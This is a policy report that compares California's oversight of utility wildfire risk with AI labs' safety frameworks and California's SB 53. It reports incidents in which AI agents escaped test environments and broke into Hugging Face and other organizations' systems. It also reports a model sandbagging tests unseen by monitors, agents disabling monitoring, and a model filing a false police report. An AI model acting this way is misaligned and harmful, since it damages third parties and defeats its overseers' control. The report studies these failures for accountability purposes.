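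The state also had a more recent warning in the 2019 Kincade Fire, which burned more than 77,000 acres after starting at a PG&E line that had been out of use for more than ten years. The electrical cause was different because PG&E had left that line energized, but the fire was another case of a utility keeping a line it no longer needed.

Edison has a reasonable argument for keeping some idle lines. A spokesman, Scott Johnson, said they could provide backup capacity or serve future growth, according to *California regulators order Edison to look for fire risks*. New transmission routes are expensive and take years to approve, so an existing one is worth keeping. But that mostly justifies keeping the land and perhaps the towers. Edison could take down the wires, which carry induced current, and put up new ones if it needed the line.

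### How the state responded

Energy Safety was stricter with Edison's first plan after the fire than it had been with the utilities' 2020 plans. In August 2025 it sent the plan back with ten critical issues to fix (*Revision Notice for Southern California Edison's 2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation Plan*, 2025). One was that Edison had committed to low targets, although its "strive targets" indicated that it could probably do much more. A company that sets its official target low can report success even in a bad year.

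On December 23, Energy Safety ordered Edison to identify the fire risks on its unused transmission lines. Petersen (2026) reported that Edison had 355 miles of them in areas of high fire risk and had to explain how it planned to use them. Edison said it was already reviewing its idle lines. The order is an improvement because it brings these lines into the wildfire planning process and requires Edison to give reasons for keeping them. However, it applies only to Edison and does not set a date after which an unused line counts as abandoned.

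Energy Safety's *Approval of Southern California Edison's 2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation Base Plan* (2026) followed in February. The agency praised Edison's inspections but told it to refine its risk models. Edison also received a new certificate after the fire.

The Legislature's main response was SB 254, which took effect on September 19, 2025. It adds $18 billion to the Wildfire Fund, half from customers and half from utility shareholders. The new money goes into a separate account for fires that start on or after that date, so the Eaton Fire falls under the original fund. The law also limits what shareholders can earn from safety work. Edison expects to exclude $2.9 billion of wildfire spending from the investments on which its shareholders earn a return, according to Edison International's *Form 10-Q* (2026).

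Edison's shareholders may still pay very little for the Eaton Fire. Customers fund the self-insurance that pays the first $1 billion of claims, and the Wildfire Fund pays claims above that amount. If the CPUC finds that Edison acted unreasonably, its safety certificate could cap the company's repayments to the fund over three years at 20% of the shareholder-financed part of its transmission and distribution system.

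Edison cut top executives' bonuses by 40%, according to Bloomberg's *Edison Slashing Top Executive Bonuses After Deadly LA Fire* (2026). State law allows a harsher arrangement, in which executives lose all their incentive pay if the utility causes a catastrophic fire that kills someone.

### Reform in 2026

SB 254 also required a study, due in April 2026, of how California should deal with wildfires and other catastrophes. The governor asked several agencies to contribute. In February, Energy Safety's *SB 254 Resiliency Study Submission to the California Earthquake Authority* (2026) made seven recommendations to the Wildfire Fund's administrator.

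The first was to modernize utility safety standards. Energy Safety wanted to require all utilities to adopt practices that some already followed voluntarily, including aerial inspections, quality checks on finished work and standards for inspection records. It also wanted utilities to replace critical equipment before it fails. These changes would address many of the problems at PG&E, including hooks that wore out unnoticed.

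Energy Safety drew these lessons from more than six years of reviewing the utilities' wildfire plans. Reviewing plans is a sensible way to find good practices, but it can easily miss hazards that the utilities left out. None of the agency's examples concerns out-of-service lines. Better equipment inventories might help, but only if someone asks what each unused line is for and what could go wrong on it.

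Another recommendation, a system for reporting safety problems without punishment, could do more to uncover unfamiliar hazards. Energy Safety modeled its proposal on a system that NASA runs for aviation. NASA's staff contact the person who made the report to learn more, write a version without identifying details and destroy the original. An engineer worried about idle lines, or about a 97-year-old transmission line like the one that started the Camp Fire, could then warn people outside the company with less risk to their career.

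The agency also wanted to tie executives' pay more closely to safety, which accounted for only about 7% to 8% of total pay for Edison's executive officers in 2025. It suggested considering whether part of a utility's revenue should depend on meeting safety standards. But it defended the certificate as an incentive to invest, and noted that the state judges a utility on "actions taken" and not on their outcome. That approach has some merit, because wind and luck affect how much a fire destroys. But it also lets a utility qualify for the certificate by doing everything in its plan, even if the plan omits the hazard that starts the next fire.

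By late 2026 the reform debate was largely about who should pay. Fire victims and consumer advocates argued that state law protected utilities too much, while Edison wanted more protection. Pizarro warned that delaying reform into 2027 would have "significant and costly consequences" (DiGangi, 2026, *Lack of wildfire reform is having 'dire and escalating impacts'*). By then, Edison and its parent company faced about 2,000 lawsuits from 38,000 plaintiffs over the fire.

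## Voluntary safety frameworks at AI labs

California's utilities need the state's approval for their wildfire plans, but no US agency has to approve an AI lab's safety framework. The lab chooses which dangers to cover, tests its own models, interprets the results and publishes its own account of them. OpenAI did all of this in the summer of 2026 with Astra, the first model it placed at the top danger level of its framework.

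### One model through a framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI selects them using five criteria of its own. One criterion, severity, requires that the capability could kill or badly hurt thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

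Each capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks without human help. OpenAI needs safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level it also needs them during development, and the framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified strong enough safeguards.

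OpenAI starts with automated tests, setting a score for each in advance that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, weighs the results with all the other evidence and doesn't have to follow the scores. The group can ask for deeper study, including by outsiders. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's top leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision.

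Less than a month passed between the first public warning about Astra and its release. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

By September 1, OpenAI was sure that its model Astra was skilled at attacking software. Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. While taking that test, Astra found and exploited two flaws that had not been public. In expert-led sessions, it also broke through a browser's defenses and ran commands on the host computer.

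In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI released Astra two days later, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

| Step | What OpenAI did | What it judged for itself |
|---|---|---|
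| Name a danger | Tracked cyberattacks as one of three dangers | Which dangers are serious enough to track |
| Set a threshold | Defined High and Critical | How capable is too capable |
| Test the model | Ran benchmarks and expert-led attacks | Which tests to run and how hard to try |
| Compare with the threshold | Declared Astra Critical on September 1 | Whether the evidence fit the definition |
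| Choose safeguards | Trained Astra to refuse, monitored it and limited access | Whether the remaining risk was low enough |
| Publish a report | Released a system card on September 3 | What to disclose and what to leave out |

OpenAI judged itself at every step, but not leniently. It put its product in the most dangerous category and delayed it. It also published unflattering results. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its visible reasoning reveals, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. This makes good test results, including OpenAI's own, less reassuring.

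The judgment about safeguards is the hardest for an outsider to check. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI sets the pass mark for each one. An outsider can read that Astra refused 91.5% of the trick requests but has no agreed standard for judging whether that is enough. OpenAI also judges its other protections against the remaining 8.5%, such as software that screens conversations.

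OpenAI also added some important caveats after the release. The change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that on September 9, six days after Astra went on sale, the company expanded its discussion of what its alignment tests could not show. It added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule to halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks after some of its other models, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back its largest training run until August 28. It complied if those controls counted as the safeguards the rule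 required, but otherwise it should have stopped all further development of Astra.

An updated framework might have settled this, and OpenAI had expected to revise it before any model became Critical. But in mid-August it was still planning the revision, and its September announcement linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI had worked out the safeguards for its most dangerous model in a few weeks, under pressure, and only its own leaders could decide whether those safeguards satisfied the rule.

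### Who decides and who checks

Anthropic also leaves the main decision to its own executives, but it gives people outside management more ways to intervene. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the report is good enough. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a say in who sits on the board.

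| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Top leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who checks inside the company | A committee of the board | The board, the trust and at least 200 employees who see the full report |
| Who checks from outside | Testers, when OpenAI thinks a model needs them and they are available | Reviewers in some cases, plus a roughly annual review of procedure |
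| How the policy changes | The Safety Advisory Group can recommend updates | The two executives propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust |
| If rivals are less careful | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, under conditions | Anthropic may proceed at high risk, if the board and the trust approve |

OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards are fairly strict. It must confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

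Anthropic has to get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge it. The trust approves the reviewers and can also ask for a review at any time. Anthropic added that power in April 2026, and it is probably the strongest check in either policy, because the trustees don't have to wait for management to decide that a threshold has been crossed.

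Management's definition of the threshold still matters. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold merely because AI tools make progress much faster than it would be without them, if other factors are slowing research and overall progress is steady. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which has proven hard to define. That explanation is plausible, but the same revision changed when an outside review is required.

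The annual outside review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. It has the same limitation as a pole inspection that compares the work only with the utility's own manual.

Outsiders can struggle even to establish who does a lab's safety work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denied. In both accounts, separate leaders handle biological and cyber risks, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a team. But it matters whether anyone still looks at all the risks together.

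According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google DeepMind and xAI have frameworks with the same basic structure. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these policies. Both companies also interpret their own rules, and several of their decisions have been controversial.

### The Seoul pledges and what followed

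At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major US AI companies promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks defining levels of risk and the safeguards each level would trigger. The companies have mostly kept their promise to write the frameworks. Gallagher cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The same report found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited and that the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain.

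xAI was late. Its draft of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version came out that August, six months after its own deadline. The new version had an unusually clear rule. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replied that a model that acts on its own, as coding models do, may be more dangerous if it is dishonest. That seems right, and xAI could have written the exception into a rule that was only a week old.

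Google changed both a threshold and a test before releasing Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Watchorn and Frederiksen, of the advocacy group Electronic Frontiers Australia, compared the old and new versions. Under the old rule, a model crossed the first cybersecurity threshold if its help cut the cost of major attacks at least tenfold. The new rule depends on how much extra harm the model could be expected to cause "at severe scale". Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older test and none of the 13 in its replacement.

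Google had a good reason to use a harder test, since a model that solves 11 of 12 problems has little room left to improve its score. But a score of zero doesn't show how close a model is to solving its first problem. And because the threshold changed too, an outsider can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed the old one. Google could have avoided the suspicion by reporting whether the model crossed the threshold under each definition.

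In February 2026 Google updated Gemini's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson told The Midas Project that the update ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher suspects that the updated mode had been running on the new model, but this is an inference from the timing.

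The same month, critics said OpenAI should have applied safeguards against its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex acting against its developers' intentions, because it had rated the model High in cybersecurity. OpenAI called its framework ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods. The framework's list of safeguards contains no such condition, although the description of the risk beside it does mention long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reading is therefore possible, but the critics' reading is more natural. A court or regulator would normally settle a question like this, but here OpenAI settled it itself and released the model.

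OpenAI made its most recent promise in September 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

The assessors have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organizations but concluded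 that the program did not meet Altman's pledge. The program is a pilot, so it could still meet the pledge later.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included the strongest commitment any of these companies had made. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

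On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a rewritten policy without that promise. The policy separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and Anthropic no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standard alone.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that one executive asked why the company should make unilateral promises "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited a lack of effective regulation.

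Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, saying the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding one could force a very expensive slowdown. He did not believe Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

These arguments have some force, since a pause by one lab might achieve little if its rivals caught up within months. But Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, had "not yet arisen". It gave up the commitment before finding out whether a pause would have persuaded other labs or governments to act.

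Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. The company had always described the policy as something it would update, and it published the change. Even so, a promise to make a large sacrifice gives little assurance if the company can withdraw it when the sacrifice looks likely. California's utilities had less freedom to withdraw their commitments, since an approved wildfire plan stayed in force until the state approved the next one.

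Anthropic has kept part of the commitment. It says it will delay development if it has a clear lead over its rivals and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors' protections if all of them have strong ones. Both promises apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic decides whether it has the evidence to trigger them.

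In August 2026 the two leading labs made different choices under their own rules. OpenAI paused some of its work, while Anthropic maintained that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and would have lost more researchers without a pause. He expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts last.

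In November, a METR report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development made some people in the field worry about how close the top companies are to having AI build more powerful models on its own. NPR reported that some of them called for new regulation against the practice. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are tied to the same kind of capability.

### Four incidents that Anthropic reported itself

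On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three outside organizations during tests. The models had reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured.

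Anthropic went back through its old records, published what it found and urged other labs to do the same. This compares well with what PG&E did after the Camp Fire, when the company told the CPUC that it had not studied which defects its earlier inspections should have caught.

Anthropic's account of the incidents changed as it learned more. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, described the steps the company was taking. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two problems with the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It moved 150 engineers to security work and ended a pause on outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models.

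On September 9 Anthropic published a longer assessment and disclosed a fourth incident. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* argues that this assessment contradicts the explanation the company gave in July. If so, the correction made Anthropic's models look worse, which is some evidence of candor, but anyone who relied on the July report would have misunderstood the problem for about a month.

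The fourth incident gives some evidence of how well Anthropic can search its own records. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic first used AI to scan 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. That search found three incidents and missed the fourth, so it caught at most three-quarters of them. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others.

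An outsider could not easily confirm that result by checking a random sample, the way Filip's team checked trees. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. Even if an auditor read 3,000 random transcripts and found nothing, the true rate could still be nearly 0.1%, or about 480,000 transcripts. A better test would be to hide some known incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

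Anthropic wrote all of these reports, and the public has no other source for most of their contents. The organizations whose systems the models entered could compare Anthropic's account with their own records. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, separately reported an incident on August 4 from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's September assessment did not yet include that incident.

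METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could provide more independent evidence. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. This is much better access than PG&E gave Envista.

An evaluator can have extensive access to a model without being fully independent. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June, OpenAI gave it the model's raw reasoning, which outsiders rarely see. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public post. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the post, so readers at least knew that OpenAI could have objected to the contents.

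### How flexible a framework should be

The labs' best argument for flexibility is that nobody yet knows how to write good fixed rules. Anthropic originally planned to test its models at least every three months. It found that this schedule led staff to favor frequent tests over thorough ones, and in 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. It also stopped naming specific tests in advance because those tests might miss new dangers or give warnings too early. PG&E's mileage targets had a similar flaw, since the company could meet them by working in areas with few dangerous trees.

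The policy analyst Dean Ball similarly argues for leaving the details out of the law, because AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. He thinks the people who build the technology should take the lead. Gallagher agrees that policymakers probably shouldn't write technical standards, but objects to letting companies write the ones they must meet. U.S. accounting offers an alternative, in which an expert nonprofit writes the rules for companies' accounts and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit.

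Much of the disagreement comes from treating who sets the tests and who judges the results as one question. A lab may need freedom to change its tests as models improve, but that doesn't mean it should also decide whether a model passed. Karnofsky's account supports separating the two roles. If a strict rule tempts a company to conclude that its model is safe, the company can loosen the rule, as Anthropic did, or let someone without a stake in the answer apply it. Anthropic says that outside bodies should ultimately decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

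An outside auditor would still need a meaningful standard to apply. Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California's SB 53. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the voluntary policy and expects that an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant, because its requirements are so easy to meet. OpenAI also has a separate document for its legal duties, although it calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

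## California's SB 53 and the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI labs to publish a safety framework, follow it and report their worst incidents to the state. The law's first big test came that July, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The state concluded that the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

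### What SB 53 requires

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, wanted to turn the labs' voluntary promises into legal duties. The strictest duties apply to companies that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model and have over $500 million in annual revenue, which in practice means a handful of labs.

Each of these companies must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments under the framework. The law does not set danger levels or name any tests. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI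 safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026).

The companies report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. Normally every three months, they send it confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

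An incident report can be very short. According to the text on Counsel Stack, it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. It does not have to explain the cause or the company's response. A company may amend its report if it learns more, but the law doesn't require it to.

SB 53 also bars labs from punishing some whistleblowers for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to deal with it. This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who maintains the servers for a test might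 not qualify, even if they were the first to notice that a model had escaped.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how serious it is. Violations include failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and not following the framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

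### When a lab has to report

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them depend on catastrophic risk, roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The table applies each definition to the break-in. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

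| Kind of incident | The break-in at Hugging Face | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person dies or is hurt | The known damage was to data, not people | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm | The known damage was far below the law's figures | No |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control, but there were no known injuries | No |
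| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but the rest is open to argument | Arguable |

Most people would probably say that OpenAI lost control of its models, and OpenAI's critics would say so in court. The incident still falls outside the third category, which covers only loss of control "causing death or bodily injury."

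The fourth category comes closest to covering the break-in. It excludes behavior that a test was designed to produce, but OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, presumably not whether they would deceive the company and leave the test. OpenAI could argue that exploiting a weak barrier isn't deception, and that copying datasets is far less serious than a catastrophe. But hundreds of agents attacked another company together for more than two days, which is at least some evidence that they could do something worse. The state's reading is reasonable, though other readings seem possible.

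In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This later discovery is harder to dismiss and sounds much more like the fourth category. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed an incident report about it, because SB 53 exempts those reports from the state's public records law.

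California's reporting threshold for utilities is much lower. The three largest must report fires their equipment starts even if nobody is hurt. If PG&E had been required to report only fatal fires, it would have reported none for 2025, and the state would have had much less evidence about which equipment was failing.

### How the break-in became public

OpenAI itself announced the incident on July 21. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, says that by the company's own account, it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

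If the incident were reportable under SB 53, it would matter whether OpenAI missed the signs or ignored them. The law gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. But if employees saw the signs and ignored them, a court might decide that the 15 days started then.

The public would have learned very little from even a prompt report to the state. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but it will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027. People learned far more from OpenAI's own posts. OpenAI had good reason to disclose the break-in, since Hugging Face already knew and could have gone public first.

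OpenAI seems to have been less forthcoming about other incidents. According to Bonta's complaint, it acknowledged to state investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta also complained that the company had not given detailed information on dozens of the incidents.

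These are one side's figures in a lawsuit, and OpenAI may have had a defensible reason for leaving some incidents out. An agent that briefly reaches the internet and does nothing there matters less than one that breaks into a company. OpenAI had also sent notices to 100 organizations it thought its models had affected by September 30, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. But if Bonta's figures are right, OpenAI decided that the public didn't need to hear about two-thirds of its incidents, and only a state investigation revealed how many there were.

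OpenAI also let outsiders examine the break-in. It worked with METR, the nonprofit that had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and with Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. An outside examination is a better check than a company's own account, but these investigators depended on OpenAI for access to its records and staff.

That dependence became more worrying in the fall. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three employees confirmed that they had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood. OpenAI said all three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

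Whether the firings were fair is hard to judge without knowing what the fired employees shared. A company has to protect some secrets even from auditors it trusts. But outside investigators often need an insider to tell them which records exist, and Envista had little such help at PG&E. OpenAI employees who work with the next investigators will probably be more careful about what they volunteer.

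SB 53 may not have protected these employees, because outside evaluators such as METR are not among the people to whom it lets whistleblowers safely report. Other California employment laws might apply. An employee who took the same concerns to the attorney general would have had a stronger claim to protection.

### A narrower law than the one Newsom vetoed

Wiener's first attempt at an AI safety law was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Eight of California's members of Congress had intervened in the debate, an unusual step for a state bill. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report's motto for regulating AI was "trust but verify", and SB 53 followed that approach.

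SB 1047 would have given labs 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The bill defined an incident as an event, whether or not anyone was hurt, that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in certain ways, such as a model doing something on its own that no user had asked for.

The Hugging Face break-in fits that definition fairly well. The agents were supposed to be taking a test, and nobody had asked them to attack another company. OpenAI might have replied that the incident revealed an existing risk without increasing it, but that would have been harder to argue than that nobody was injured. Pho reported that Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill.

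California could have used SB 1047's definition without the rest of the bill. SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to *California's SB 53* by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. Even if the critics were right, their objection has nothing to do with when a company should report an incident.

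SB 53 seems to have become narrower as it moved through the Legislature. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of incidents that labs would have to report, and did not mention injuries. The press release was only a summary, so the bill may already have contained more conditions, but a reader of the release would have expected an event like the break-in to count. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying weakened the law before it passed.

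The final version also dropped the attorney general's power to write rules under the law, FPF notes. Instead, the state's Department of Technology makes recommendations to the Legislature. So after the break-in, Bonta couldn't issue a rule lowering the threshold.

There are decent arguments for a high threshold. AI models misbehave in small ways all the time, and a lab that had to report every case could bury the few important reports under thousands of trivial ones. The Office of Emergency Services is also new to this work. But a threshold can exclude trivial incidents without requiring an injury. It could cover any break-in at another organization, or any case where a lab learns from someone else what its models did.

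### What OpenAI asked California to change

OpenAI proposed a lower threshold on August 21. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company, which had opposed SB 53, was the first major lab to ask California to strengthen it. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

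OpenAI's proposed definition would cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" might extend this to failed attempts. The next table compares how the proposal and current law would treat four events. Two of them come from Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit that four nonprofits brought against five AI companies. The table's answers are judgments about how the wording would apply, except that the state has given its view on the first event.

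| Event | Reportable under SB 53 now? | Covered by OpenAI's wording? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Yes |
| An OpenAI agent gets into an Australian government healthcare database | Probably not | Probably |
| An Anthropic model sends a false report to Philadelphia police | Probably not | No |
| OpenAI's agents disable its internal monitoring | Possibly | No |

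OpenAI's change would be an improvement, and it would have covered the company's own most embarrassing incident. But it is modeled so closely on that incident that it could miss other serious ones. A false police report could put someone in danger without compromising any confidential information. Disabling a lab's monitoring harms no third party at first, but it could prevent the lab from noticing an attack on one. If lawmakers add OpenAI's wording, they should keep the current category for deceptive models and make it easier to meet.

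Extending the law to models in training would matter less for incident reporting than it might seem. SB 53 already requires reports to state whether an incident involved internal use, so lawmakers clearly expected some reports about models that the public couldn't use. The requirement that someone be hurt was a bigger obstacle to reporting. The proposed duty to monitor is more valuable than the extension, because labs can't report incidents they don't notice.

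OpenAI may have had mixed motives. It was already in trouble over the break-in, and a stronger law would also bind its competitors. But a company that asks for a rule it has just failed to meet will find it harder to object to that rule later. The Legislature was unlikely to act quickly because its session ended on August 31, ten days after OpenAI made its request.

### The missing risk tiers

The clearest allegation that OpenAI violated SB 53 concerns its Frontier Governance Framework and has little to do with hacking. OpenAI published the framework in May 2026 and uses it to meet the law's requirements. It commits OpenAI to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to put the model in one of three tiers for each.

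OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project found no mention of the tiers in the published reports on any of these releases, and Nolan and Forlini confirm this. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has violated SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini it was "confident" that it had complied, and pointed to the evaluations it publishes under its older Preparedness Framework.

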